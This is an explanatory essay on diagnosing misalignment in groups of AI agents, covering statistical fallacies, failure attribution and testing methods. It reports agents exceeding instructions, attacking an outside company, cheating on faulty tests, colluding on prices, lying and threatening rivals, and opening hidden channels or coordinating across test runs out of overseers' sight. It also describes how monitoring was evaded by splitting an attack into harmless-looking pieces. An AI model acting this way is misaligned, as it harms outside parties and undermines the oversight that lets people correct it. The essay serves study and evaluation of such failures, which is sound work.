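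DeepMind's researchers propose that swarms govern themselves much as Ostrom's villages did, through rules that members help to choose and penalties that increase with repeated offences. They also want developers to provide attractive, monitored channels, because agents without any may create hidden ones. The Hugging Face incident shows that agents can create hidden channels when isolation is poor. But the DeepMind experiment, as the press describes it, had no comparison group without channels, so it cannot show that open channels reduce cheating. In that experiment, the shared library helped the trick spread.

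### Two swarms and many differences

The two cases differ in too many ways to show either that Gemini is better aligned than OpenAI's internal model or that agents behave better when they can talk openly.

| | Hugging Face incident | DeepMind experiment |
|---|---|---|
| **Models** | Mostly one internal OpenAI model | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| **Communication** | Forbidden and improvised | Provided |
| **Way to report a problem** | None that agents easily found | Feedback system |
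| **Tasks** | Hacking, often impossible by the permitted route | Mathematics, from easy problems to unproved conjectures |
| **Offence** | Attacking an outside company | Submitting worthless proofs |
| **Participation** | Over 90% of agents already established on the board | 14 of the 38 agents that noticed the trick |

Having a channel for reporting misconduct may matter a lot. Some of OpenAI's agents wrote that they had no way to report what they saw, or that reporting wasn't their job, and a few took their concerns to the message board. When one agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (tricking a person into giving access), and the first agent complied. So these agents could enforce a rule on one another even in the middle of an attack, but the only authority they consulted was a group already breaking the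 rules.

### The rerun that would decide

OpenAI could settle much of this by repeating the test in a properly sealed environment, with a dummy company in place of Hugging Face. It would randomly assign possible or impossible tasks to copies of both models. Half of the agents in each condition would have access to a message board where an attack had begun, and the other half would work alone. The agents working alone would also need the information on the board, without the messages from peers. Otherwise, they might not attack simply because they didn't know how.

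If agents attacked as often alone as with the board, the fault would lie mainly in the model or the task, but if they attacked only with the board, their interaction would matter much more. OpenAI could then test one part of DeepMind's proposal by giving some agents a reporting channel. For either test, it would first have to restore the internal model, which it says it has deactivated and encrypted.

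*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) made a similar comparison for a much smaller offence. Agents received programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code would fail it. Their instructions told them not to tailor code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete. Of the agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna, 7% cheated when working alone. In teams, 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it saw an accepted cheat.

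As with the invented models A and B, testing GPT-5.6-luna alone would have missed most of the danger, but replacing it with Claude Opus 5.5 would have removed the problem without any other change to the team.

Much of the effect didn't require other agents, though. When Vaid told lone agents that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. The agents seem to have taken acceptance as permission, and a single-agent test could include the same statement about acceptance. Showing lone agents a working cheat without saying where it came from had a smaller effect, raising the number that cheated from 4 to 12 out of 60.

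Agents were more likely to ignore a warning if the system had already accepted the cheat. After an honest agent had warned the team, 82% of agents copied an accepted cheat, compared with 20% for a cheat with no label. Vaid suggests that this helps explain why DeepMind's whistleblowers couldn't stop the trick from spreading. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

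Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Results varied greatly between problems. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread on one problem, but all 3,055 agents that worked on another followed the rule. Copying a few lines of code is also very different from attacking a company, so we can't infer from these percentages what OpenAI's agents would have done alone.

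In both swarms, agents cheated deliberately, so neither is a clean example of well-behaved agents in a bad system. However, the groups helped the cheating spread, and the faulty tests gave agents the opportunity to cheat. Unlike the forty purchasing agents, many of OpenAI's agents wrote in their own logs that they were exceeding their instructions.

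## Which inferences between aggregate harm and individual goals fail?

Without logs like those of OpenAI's agents, people must infer agents' goals from what their group did, or predict what a group will do from tests of single agents. Both kinds of inference can fail in ways logicians and statisticians have long known. Each is sound only if a further premise is true, which people often leave unstated.

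### Safe parts, unsafe whole

The fallacy of composition is inferring that a group has a property because every member has it. Suppose a clinic has one agent that can read patients' records but can't send anything outside the building, and another that can send emails but can't open the records. Neither agent can leak a record by itself, but together they can if the first can pass text to the second.

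In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) proves a general version of this. Each agent has a set of abilities, and rules determine which abilities together unlock a new one. Two agents that each lack a different prerequisite for a forbidden ability are safe alone but can reach it together. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine permissions. The inference would be sound if every ability needed only one prerequisite, because anything the pair could do, one of them could already do alone. But 42.6% of the 900 tool-using runs that Spera examined, all from public benchmarks, contained a step with several prerequisites. This figure doesn't measure how often such steps lead to anything dangerous.

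Some properties carry over to the group. If each of forty agents can spend at most $1,000 a day, the group can spend at most $40,000 a day. For properties that depend on an agent's surroundings, engineers use assume-guarantee reasoning. They show that each part behaves well under certain conditions, then check that the other parts maintain those conditions. For example, a purchasing agent might order sensibly as long as the published stock level reflects what patients need, but that condition would fail if the other thirty-nine agents ordered early.

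It can also be impossible to prove that each agent is safe. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) describes an agent that runs one program and, if that program finishes, runs a dangerous one. The agent is safe only if the first program runs forever, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can determine this for every program. If memory and running time are limited, the question can always be answered, but doing so may take an impractical amount of computation. These are worst cases, and some agents are easy to check, such as one that can only look up stock levels.

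The members' own alignment can help prevent harm even if it isn't sufficient, although Bajaj and colleagues think that alignment research focuses on the wrong thing. If the agent that sends emails refused to send medical records to strangers, the leak would not happen.

### Harm that nobody wanted

The fallacy of division is to infer that members have a property because their group has it. An example is concluding that forty agents each wanted to hoard because together they emptied a wholesaler. The discursive dilemma shows that a group can even adopt, through voting, a decision that every member thinks is mistaken.

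Division can also mislead when the agents misbehaved. The agents that attacked Hugging Face exceeded their instructions, but most were trying to pass a test, so it would be wrong to infer that they wanted to damage the company. Training them to be kinder to other companies might not make them less willing to cheat on tests.

We can infer the members' aims from the harm if the harm would have been very unlikely without those aims. The agreement on minimum prices that Anthropic's sellers made in a private channel meets this condition, but matching published prices would not.

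### Robinson's census figures

Correlations between group averages can also mislead us about the groups' members. Inferring facts about individuals from such correlations is called the ecological fallacy. The best-known demonstration is Robinson's (1950) *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, which used 1930 US census data on about 97 million people aged ten or over.

| Correlation with illiteracy | Foreign birth | Being Black |
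|---|---|---|
| **Between individuals** | 0.118 | 0.203 |
| **Between the 48 states** | −0.526 | 0.773 |
| **Between nine regions** | −0.619 | 0.946 |

About 9.9% of immigrants were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of people born in the United States, so foreign birth was weakly associated with illiteracy. Yet states with more immigrants had less illiteracy. Few immigrants lived in the South, where illiteracy among people born in the country was highest. Someone with only the state figures would have concluded that immigrants were more literate than everyone else. The link between race and illiteracy has the right sign in the state and regional figures, but it looks much stronger than it is.

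Robinson also worked out when the two kinds of correlation agree. Let r be the correlation across all individuals, and w the average correlation between individuals within the same area. Let s and t measure how strongly each trait clusters by area, from 0 (the same rate everywhere) to 1 (no variation within any area). The correlation between areas equals r only if

w = r(1 − st)/√((1 − s²)(1 − t²)).

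The number multiplying r here is never less than 1. The correlation within a typical area would therefore have to be at least as strong as in the whole population, and usually stronger. Robinson thought this almost never happens, because people in the same area tend to be more alike than people in general.

According to *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics* (2011), the psychologist E. L. Thorndike described this mistake in 1939, before Robinson's paper, and Selvin gave it its present name in 1958.

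Suppose a survey finds that companies with more reviewing agents have more security breaches. The reviewers may not be causing the breaches, because companies may add reviewers where the work is already risky. Webster (2007), in *Bias magnification in ecologic studies*, examines three sources of error in such comparisons. Because of these errors, we could blame the reviewers only if the companies were otherwise alike, reviewers had the same effect in all of them, and the records correctly identified the reviewers. Wakefield (2009) concludes in *Multi-level modelling, the ecologic fallacy, and hybrid study designs* that group data can reveal individual associations only in very rare situations.

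### Better on every task, worse overall

Suppose a company compares the failures of two invented models, X and Y.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard tasks** | 90 of 900 (10%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| **Easy tasks** | 1 of 100 (1%) | 18 of 900 (2%) |
| **All tasks** | 91 of 1,000 (9.1%) | 38 of 1,000 (3.8%) |

Model X fails half as often as model Y on both hard and easy tasks, but more than twice as often overall, because 90% of X's tasks are hard and 90% of Y's are easy. If half of each model's tasks were hard and half were easy, X would fail 5.5% of the time and Y 11%. This is Simpson's paradox, which *Individuals are not small groups, II* (Kurz, 2019) describes as closely related to the ecological fallacy.

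A company that looked only at the totals might replace X with Y. On X's tasks, Y would fail about 182 times, compared with 91 for X. The totals would be comparable if both models had received similar tasks, which the company could arrange by assigning tasks at random.

Splitting the results by difficulty can also mislead, particularly when agents work together. If some tasks became hard because X left the shared code in a mess, that difficulty is part of the harm X did, and comparing the models on equally hard tasks would hide that part of the harm. So someone has to rate each task's difficulty before either model can affect it.

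### Good for one clinic, bad for the region

Facts about individuals can also lead to false conclusions about groups. Suppose two regions have 40 clinics each. In the first, 10 clinics order antibiotics early and 1 of them runs out, while 6 of the other 30 run out. In the second, 30 clinics order early and 9 of them run out, while 6 of the other 10 run out. In both regions, ordering early halves a clinic's risk. But the second region, where more clinics order early, has 15 shortages, and the first has 7.

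An adviser who saw only the figures for clinics might recommend that everyone order early. If the rush caused the extra shortages, this advice would make them worse. The inference holds only if one clinic's order has no effect on the others.

Some causes do work that way. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* gives the example of asbestos, which can cause disease only in people exposed to it. The paper warns that fear of the ecological fallacy has led many researchers to assume that findings about individuals are always closer to the truth than findings about groups. For the clinics, a finding about individuals is accurate but doesn't answer the question being asked.

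Researchers who use language models to simulate human societies face a similar problem. Each simulated person may talk convincingly, but *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) warns that the models' biases and the similarity among their personas can grow as the agents interact. The simulated society may then look realistic for reasons unrelated to how the real one works. To trust its predictions, researchers would have to test whether it responds to changes as a real society does.

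### Can a bad outcome prove misalignment?

People can also draw the wrong conclusion about a single agent from the harm it causes. Großmann objects to inferring misalignment from outcomes because anyone can choose the standard after seeing the outcome. If patients go without antibiotics, a critic can say the agents should have protected supply, but if the same agents had bought too much and the medicine had expired, the critic could say they should have saved money.

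An aligned agent can also cause harm by accident, and a misaligned agent can cause none, for example when a cap on orders stops it from hoarding. Großmann notes that recent definitions from OpenAI and METR count unauthorized or deceptive behaviour as misalignment whether or not it does damage. Judging alignment by consequences can also require knowledge that nobody has yet. In one of Großmann's examples, an AI system helps a drug company improve how two proteins interact. If a new pathogen later turns out to rely on a closely related interaction, the same capability could be used for harm, but the system could not have predicted this.

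Harm is still evidence of misalignment, though not proof. Suppose 2% of groups of purchasing agents contain a hoarder, and these groups always have a shortage after a late delivery, as do 10% of the other groups. Among 100 groups with a late delivery, we would expect about 12 shortages, 2 of them in groups with a hoarder. A shortage therefore raises the probability that a group contains a hoarder from 2% to about 17%. This is enough to justify reading the logs, but a shortage alone doesn't justify replacing the agents.

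By contrast, Großmann associates Gabriel and Keeling with a broader sense of misalignment, in which harm to society can itself make a system misaligned. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue that it isn't enough for AI to follow people's intentions or to be helpful, honest and harmless. They think people affected by an AI system are owed a justification for how it operates, so they want its principles chosen through a fair process. An agent that served its own clinic perfectly while depriving other clinics' patients would be hard to justify to those patients.

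*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) counts an assistant as misaligned if it disproportionately favours its user at society's expense, for example by creating negative externalities, or if it favours society too much at the user's expense. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) distinguishes direct alignment, which is alignment with the operator's goals, from social alignment, which is alignment with everyone's goals. It gives the example of a system that provides users with the social contact it promised but also creates echo chambers and damages democracy. We would have to call that system a success if alignment meant only direct alignment.

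The two sides are less opposed than they seem, because a target can mention consequences and still be fixed in advance, as the health authority's was. But missing such a target would show only that the system had failed. Concluding that the individual agents were misaligned would repeat the fallacy of division, unless each agent's own target covered other clinics' patients and the agent could have foreseen the effect on them.

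### When "the system did it" explains too little

People who have learned to avoid blaming individual agents can make the opposite mistakes. One is to treat the word "emergent" as an explanation. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) uses the word for behaviour that arises when a single agent gets tools and memory, and also for behaviour that arises between agents. It then looks for mechanisms at different scales, from the local rules by which agents respond to one another to cascades through a whole population. In the rush at the wholesaler, agents ordered more when the published stock level fell. Knowing this suggests that hiding the level might slow the rush, whereas calling the rush emergent doesn't suggest any remedy.

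Another mistake is to excuse a faulty model because a system was involved. The hoarding agent worked in a market with no cap on orders, which made the shortage possible. But the missing cap excuses the agent only if a well-aligned agent would also have hoarded. Vaid's experiment allows this kind of comparison, because Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in a situation where most GPT-5.6-luna agents did. Blaming the situation for that cheating would be as wrong as ignoring the situation, which is the fundamental attribution error.

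A third way to overlook a faulty agent is to call it aligned because it passed one test. An agent that misbehaves in 3% of runs has about a 5% chance of getting through 100 runs without a fault. If forty such agents acted independently, at least one would misbehave on about 70% of occasions. A researcher could then report that forty aligned agents had formed a misaligned group, when one misaligned agent had caused the harm. The test would justify calling the agents aligned only if it covered the conditions they met in the group and included enough runs to find rare faults. Even then, a good score may overstate how safe a model is. Großmann cites work by Deckenbach and colleagues, who found that models refused more harmful requests on safety tests after training on texts about how such tests work.

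### The problem of many hands

A wrong diagnosis affects both what people repair and whom they hold responsible.

| Wrong diagnosis | Likely response | Effect on responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent passed its test, so the group is safe | More tests of single agents | Nobody has to check the connections between them |
| The shortage proves that the agents are hoarders | Retraining forty sensible agents | Their developers take the blame for the market's design |
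| Model X fails more often overall, so it is worse | Replacing X with Y | X's developer takes the blame for the company's choice of tasks |
| The shortage was emergent | Waiting to see whether it happens again | Nobody has a duty to act |
| The market made the hoarder do it | A cap on orders in one region | The developer can sell the same agent elsewhere |

Even a correct diagnosis may not make it obvious who is to blame. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for any one decision. Thompson argued that we should ask what each person contributed and knew, rather than blame whoever is at the top or the organization as a whole.

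After the antibiotic shortage, the developers can say that their agents followed instructions, each clinic manager that the order looked normal, and the wholesaler that it published its stock level to help customers plan. They could all be right. Each clinic can also correctly say that the shortage would have happened without its order. But concluding that the forty orders together made no difference would be another fallacy of composition.

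Großmann argues that people should remain responsible for actions they delegate to AI, and that those who deploy agents or give them resources should remain identifiable and accountable. When many people contribute to a shortage, it helps to separate blame for it from the duty to prevent another. If we judge people by what they could have known, perhaps nobody was at fault the first time. Afterwards, the wholesaler knows that publishing its stock level can start a rush. If it changes nothing and patients go without medicine again, it can't claim that it couldn't have known.

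## Which methods detect which kind of misalignment?

To avoid these wrong diagnoses, people need evidence about both the agents and their interactions. Developers have tested single models for years. Tests of groups are newer and more expensive, and they can mislead in ways that single-model tests can't.

### Testing one model

A behavioural evaluation puts a model in a chosen situation many times and counts how often it misbehaves. If the model never misbehaves in n independent runs, we can be 95% confident that its true rate of misbehaviour is below about 3/n. So 300 clean runs rule out a rate above 1%, but only for situations like the ones tested.

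An audit for hidden goals checks whether a model behaves well for the wrong reasons. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the software that scored its answers, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth failed, but it could only send the model questions and had no access to its internal workings or training data, as is usually the case for outside auditors. A goal that developers planted may also be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

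Interpretability researchers look inside a model and can sometimes find signs of things it doesn't write down, such as its recognition that it is being tested. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed signs of this recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, so its good behaviour had depended partly on recognising them. But researchers can interpret only some of what happens inside a model.

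As of 2026, none of these three methods can certify that a model is aligned, but they are the best way to catch an agent like the hoarder before anyone uses it. An audit is weakest against goals that depend on the situation. OpenAI's agents did a lot of damage while trying to pass a test, and they didn't need a goal that they would have pursued elsewhere. Anderson therefore warns against arguing that a model is safe because it doesn't pursue a consistent goal across contexts.

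Testing an agent alone also leaves its interactions untested, because in a group much of what it reads comes from other agents. A tester could write those messages in advance, but would have to guess their content. Checking each agent's record separately can also miss harm that is spread across several agents. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group, GTG-1002, had used Claude for espionage by splitting the work into harmless-looking pieces for different agents. The company's monitoring did not identify the pieces as parts of an attack.

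A test of single agents may turn into a test of a group without the tester noticing. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that copies of Mythos 5 had coordinated across separate test runs through public code repositories, and had used accounts that other agents had created. Runs that influence one another are not independent, so the 3/n rule no longer holds.

### Comparing one agent with a group

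The most direct test of whether interaction affects behavior is a matched comparison, in which one agent and a group get the same task, information and total budget. If the group misbehaves more often, working together increases misbehavior, though the comparison doesn't show why.

Comparing coordinated agents with independent ones is misleading if the two groups differ in anything besides coordination. Anderson describes an experiment in which Anthropic compared a coordinated swarm with independent agents that each searched a different section of code for security flaws. The two arrangements found about the same number of flaws, adjusted for how much text the agents had processed. Without that adjustment, a tester could mistake the effect of extra work for a benefit of coordination. Anderson expects coordination to help more in real attacks, where many agents can act before the defenders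 respond.

It is also easy to overstate how much evidence a group provides. Agents that influence one another are not separate observations. If the behaviour of any two agents in a group of k has a correlation of ρ, the group provides about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent agents. With 30 agents and a correlation of 0.3, that is about three.

Matched comparisons require many runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between misbehaviour rates of 5% and 10%, a tester needs about 430 runs of each arrangement. If the group has 30 members, the group runs alone require almost 13,000 agents.

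A comparison at one group size may not hold at another, so testers can vary the number of agents, their starting choices and who can see or message whom. This can expose tipping points, like the preference that reversed only in groups of six or more, and results that depend on the group's history. But testing five sizes, five starting states and four networks means 100 combinations, or 2,500 group runs if each is repeated 25 times.

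Changing the number of agents can also change something else by accident. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* gives the example of a turn-taking rule that works for a few agents but breaks down when many of them flood the channel to get in first. A tester might wrongly conclude that large groups cannot cooperate, when they only need a better turn-taking rule.

### Predicting the group from one agent

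A method that takes less compute is to test one agent with made-up reports of what others have chosen and measure how its own choices change. From this response curve, we can calculate whether a majority could keep a group of such agents stuck on its choice, and roughly how many stubborn agents it would take to switch the group to another.

In the opinion example, the two invented agents picked their default 69% and 77% of the time on an even split, and only one of them could form a trapped group. Telling them apart as reliably as above takes about 480 answers from each, or 960 in all. A single run with 50 agents that each answer 20 times takes 1,000 answers.

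The prediction can be wrong if real agents remember earlier rounds, argue with one another or see different information. An agent may also react differently to an invented list than to other agents it can question. Running the full group a few times is therefore a sensible check before anyone relies on the calculation.

### Taking away influences and members

Once a group has changed, a tester can remove the suspected cause. If the group goes back, the change depended on continuing pressure. If it doesn't, the members are now sustaining the change themselves, as the Gemma agents did after the stubborn agents left.

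The usual mistake is to remove the source but leave its traces, for example by deleting a cheating agent but leaving its code in the shared library. Stopping the test too early can also make a slow recovery look like a permanent change. The test is easy to run in a laboratory, but a company may have to interrupt a working system to try it.

OpenAI carried out an accidental version of this when it wiped the messages on its internal system in July. Agents were communicating again soon after the tests restarted, so the old messages were not the only cause. Anderson adds that repeated clean-ups could favour the groups best at hiding, because those groups survive.

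Replacing members tests whether the outcome depends on who is in the group. A tester can replace one agent, then a quarter of them, then half, then all, using agents that run on a different model with the same instructions. If the outcome is the same after every agent has been replaced, the rules or the surroundings probably produce it. Replacing only one agent would not distinguish forty hoarders from forty sensible buyers, because thirty-nine of the original agents would remain in either case.

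Complete replacement can mislead too. Two models may share a flaw because their developers trained them in similar ways. The new model may also be worse at the job, and a shortage could disappear only because that model fails to place orders. Most of the effort goes into finding a second model that can do the work.

### Do simulations predict deployment?

A health authority can't repeatedly let a wholesaler run out of stock to find the cause, but it can test the effects of late deliveries in an agent-based simulation, a program in which many agents act according to stated rules or a language model's answers. This can reveal possible failures before they hurt anyone. Flint and colleagues reduced the computation needed by reusing stored answers, although they checked their results only against direct runs of the same artificial game.

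A simulation misleads when it leaves out something that drives the real system. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* reviews earlier simulations and finds that each lacked some basic feature of a society. Park and colleagues' agents acted autonomously but had cooperative goals. Piao and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents and produced polarization, but their agents also had cooperative goals, and the designers had fixed the rules. Neither simulation could reveal much about agents that work for rival owners and try to get around a platform's rules.

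So far, little evidence shows that simulations of language-model agents predict what happens in deployment. Anderson cites work by Papadopoulos and colleagues, who studied how misaligned ideas spread between agents and found the risk easy to reduce with current models. Anderson suggests this result may reflect the difficulty of simulating realistic spread, since researchers have to choose ideas that would arise and catch on in a real swarm.

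Anthropic had more success in the other direction when it reproduced a fight between agents that it had first seen in real use, but it already knew what to look for.

A fair test would require a forecast. The health authority could fit its simulation to two past late deliveries, then write down how many clinics it expects to run out after the third, and how many if the wholesaler hides its stock level. Many simulations could reproduce the first two shortages, but fewer would correctly predict the effect of an untried change. Carichon and colleagues want researchers to build simulations and benchmarks for interacting agents soon, before the interactions become too complex to control.

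### Evidence from real markets, messages and incidents

Regulators often cannot access the agents, but they can screen prices for signs of collusion. In 2006, Rosa Abrantes-Metz and colleagues published a study of a conspiracy to rig bids for frozen fish sold to the US military. When the conspiracy collapsed, the average price fell by 16% and the standard deviation of prices more than tripled. Unusually high and steady prices are therefore a reason to investigate further.

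Price screening is easy when prices are public, but it raises false alarms. Steady prices may only reflect steady costs, and language-model sellers can charge identical prices out of a shared habit, as the Gemini sellers did. A regulator can learn more by watching what follows a price cut. If rivals punish the cut and prices then climb back, ordinary competition becomes a less likely explanation, though prices still don't establish whether the sellers had an agreement.

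If investigators have the agents' messages, they can map who contacted whom and trace how a practice spread. They can then identify the agent that started it, a channel nobody authorized, or a fact that never reached the agent that needed it. This method requires complete logs, which companies may refuse to share when the agents have different owners.

The most common error here is to assume that agents in contact have influenced one another. Anderson distinguishes agents that spread a behaviour to one another from agents that pick it up from the same surroundings, such as a shared code library or a popular website. In the second case, cutting every link between the agents would not change the behaviour. Agents might also hide meaning in ordinary text. Anderson warns that adding an AI grader to catch bad behaviour during training may only teach models to hide it better, if the behaviour still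 earns a high reward.

Investigating a real incident avoids artificial conditions. The reports on the Hugging Face attack established how the agents communicated and what reasons many of them gave, which no price screen could do. But investigators usually see only cases that ended badly, so they cannot tell how often similar agents behaved well. They also need access that a company may limit, and the logs can be too long for people to read.

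### Who made the mistake, and at which step?

When a team of agents fails at a shared task, its engineers usually want to know which agent to fix. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could identify that agent from the record of a failed run. Its dataset, Who&When, contains 184 such records from 127 agent teams. For each record, three experts named the agent responsible and the step at which it made the decisive error. The labelling took them 84 hours, and each expert was initially unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels.

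The best method for finding the agent gave GPT-4o the whole record at once, and it was right 53.5% of the time. Going through the record one step at a time worked better for finding the exact step, but succeeded in only 14.2% of cases. Random guessing would have averaged about 21% for the agent and 12% for the step. The methods did better at picking out the agent that failed most often across many runs, which may be enough for a company deciding what to improve first.

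Later researchers looked for ways to produce labels with less human work. In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a program take a failed run, correct one step at a time from the beginning, and run the team again after each correction. The first correction that led to success marked the decisive error. They also took successful runs and damaged one step in each. They trained a small model on over 2,000 labelled runs, and it beat much larger models on Who&When by up to 18 percentage points.

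By late 2026, results had improved considerably.

| Method | Failed runs | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Yin and colleagues | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| *CoLFA* | Who&When | 65–70% | 45–47% |
| *DeFA* | Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| *CoLFA* | LongRCA, 156 steps on average | 52% | 22–24% |
| *DeFA* | 300 runs with planted errors | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| *RecordRoute* | 6,257 runs with planted errors (average across software frameworks) | 85.1% | 88.5% |
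| *RecordRoute* | TraceElephant, natural errors | Not measured | 27.1% |
| *RecordRoute* | CatchBench, natural errors | Not measured | 37.5% |

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest figures on Who&When. Its method maps which steps used information from earlier ones and follows a suspected error forwards. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings, a second agent overlooked a film when comparing the table with another list, and the final answer was five instead of six. The method correctly attributed the error to the second agent, because the table had contained the film.

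*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result and works backwards through each handoff between agents. It uses about 7,000 tokens per run on Who&When, while the rival method that uses the most tokens needs more than 100,000, so token use is no longer the main obstacle.

Some of the improvement since 2025 comes from how researchers test and score the methods. Zhang, Yin and colleagues gave equal weight to short and long records, and withheld the correct answer to the task in half of their tests. The later figures pool all 184 records, 126 of which are short. Luo and colleagues also supplied the correct answers. Their method found the exact step in only 28% to 33% of the longer Who&When records.

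Planted errors make the problem look easier than it is. *ReCast* (2026) describes a larger dataset, Who&When Pro, made by inserting one error into each successful run and keeping only the runs in which the team then fails. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) averaged 88.5% accuracy in finding the exact step where the error occurred across the eight software frameworks behind these runs, but only 27.1% and 37.5% on two collections of natural failures. The comparison is not quite fair, because they had far fewer natural failures to train on and the records in one collection, TraceElephant, were about four times as long, but natural failures are the kind an engineer debugging a real team faces.

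Duan and colleagues' method also did poorly on software frameworks it had not been trained on. It found the right step 49% of the time overall, no more often than always blaming the last step. On CatchBench, though, the error was among its top three candidates in 78% of cases, and a shortlist like that could save a human investigator a lot of reading.

### When there is no single culprit

Methods that blame a failure on one agent assume that only one is responsible. Zhang, Yin and colleagues call an error decisive if correcting it, and letting the run continue from there, would turn failure into success. If several errors are decisive, they blame the agent that made the earliest one. Suppose a finance agent reports a wrong figure and a reviewing agent fails to catch it. Correcting either error would save the project, but they would blame only the finance agent, because its error came first.

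If two agents each make a separate fatal mistake, correcting one leaves the other, so neither mistake is decisive. The same is true of the rush at the wholesaler, where changing any one of the forty clinics' orders would hardly have helped. By the definition, no agent is responsible in either case. But a program that must always name an agent will still do so, and its users may then retrain a sensible one.

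Testers could instead look for the smallest set of agents whose correction prevents the harm. With forty different agents, there are 780 pairs to try and about 138 billion sets of twenty. If the agents are copies in similar positions, testers can just correct one, then two, and so on, which takes at most forty steps.

Even experts often disagree about where a team went wrong. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experts independently marked every faulty step in 289 records. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, 16.2% were marked by all three and 56.1% by only one. For example, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another thinks it reasonable to start by writing code.

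In and colleagues conclude that language models had seemed bad at this task mainly because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer. Their evidence only partly supports this. Models ranked the faulty steps much better than chance, but that is easier than finding the decisive one. The experts may also have disagreed about how bad a step must be to count as faulty, so their disagreement doesn't show that each disputed failure had several causes.

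Intervention can help settle such disputes. *Dittany* (2026) mentions DoVer, a method that changes the suspected cause of a failure and runs the team again. If no single change makes the run succeed, that is a reason to suspect a combination of causes. Reruns take more resources than reading a record, and because models' answers vary, one successful rerun could be luck.

Some explanations of team failures trace them to the individual agents. In *A Sober Look at Agentic Misalignment in Automated Workflows*, Ye, Yuan and colleagues (2026) examine teams that fail even though each member does well alone. They argue that agents often follow general habits from training instead of their assigned roles. If a writer and a checker need to act differently but behave almost identically, at least one of them will usually be wrong. Clearer evidence about each agent's role may fix that, but it wouldn't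 help the forty clinics, whose agents all had the same role and understood it.

### What developers test before release

Developers do little testing of groups of agents before they release a model, according to Anderson's August 2026 review for the Cooperative AI Foundation. The system card for Claude Opus 5, the report Anthropic published with the model, includes some basic tests of what groups of agents can do. Anderson found only one other multi-agent test in any developer's system cards, Vending-Bench Arena, in which agents run competing vending-machine businesses. Later releases may have included more.

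That one test has already shown that testing several agents together can expose misconduct by an individual model, which the developer can then correct. After Anthropic introduced training to make Claude more resistant to hostile agents, Claude lied to rivals and threatened them in the arena, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to that training and to training on business tasks. It left out both kinds of training for Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared.

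But a competitive market, such as a vending-machine contest, wouldn't reveal the kind of deference that OpenAI saw among its agents. OpenAI believes they deferred to one another partly because it had trained them to work under a coordinating agent. Anderson considers it important to learn how readily an agent will drop its own task for one that a group assigns. Developers could measure this by having other agents offer it a different task while it works, and varying how many of them do so.

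The group tests in the Opus 5 system card also measure only what groups can do. Anthropic has separately studied what groups tend to do, but research published later does not help a customer choosing a model on release day.

### Choosing the tests

| Method | Misaligned agent | Misaligned system |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural evaluation | Misbehaviour in the situations tested | Usually nothing |
| Hidden-goal audit | A goal that persists across situations | Nothing |
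| Interpretability | Some internal signs of misbehaviour | Nothing directly |
| One agent against a group | How the agent behaves alone | Whether working together changes the result |
| Varying size, start and connections | Little | Tipping points and dependence on history |
| Response curve | Readiness to follow others | Where a simple group would settle |
| Removing an influence | Whether a bad agent's pressure is still needed | Whether the group sustains the change itself |
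| Replacing members | Whether the outcome depends on the model | Whether the rules produce it with other members |
| Simulation | Only what the designers build in | Possible failures before deployment |
| Price screening | Nothing about a seller's aims | Prices that need an explanation |
| Message networks | Who started or spread a practice | Hidden channels and lost information |
| Incident investigation | Breaches and stated reasons | How the events unfolded |
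| Failure attribution | A suspect agent and step | Little, because it assumes one decisive error |

Suppose a dozen of the forty clinics have run out of an antibiotic after a late delivery, and nobody knows why. The health authority should first save the logs, instructions and model versions, because suppliers may update the agents at any time. It can also cap orders immediately, which would help whether one agent is hoarding or many are rushing to order.

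Next, it should estimate how many clinics would have run out with fixed weekly orders. If two would have, the agents' behaviour accounts for the other ten shortages. Investigators can then search the logs for broken rules, such as false product codes. Suppose they find that one agent bought six weeks' supply and hid the surplus, and they calculate that its order left one other clinic short. That agent needs retraining or replacing, but its order doesn't account for the other nine shortages.

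The investigators should now look for something the other agents had in common. Suppose those agents exchanged no messages but all read the wholesaler's published stock level. A few hundred short tests would show whether a single agent orders early when the level falls. If it does, the investigators can simulate the late delivery with all forty agents, including a corrected version of the hoarder, and change one thing at a time.

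| Simulated late delivery | Runs with a serious shortage, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Original model, stock level visible | 45 |
| Original model, stock level hidden | 5 |
| Different model, stock level visible | 41 |

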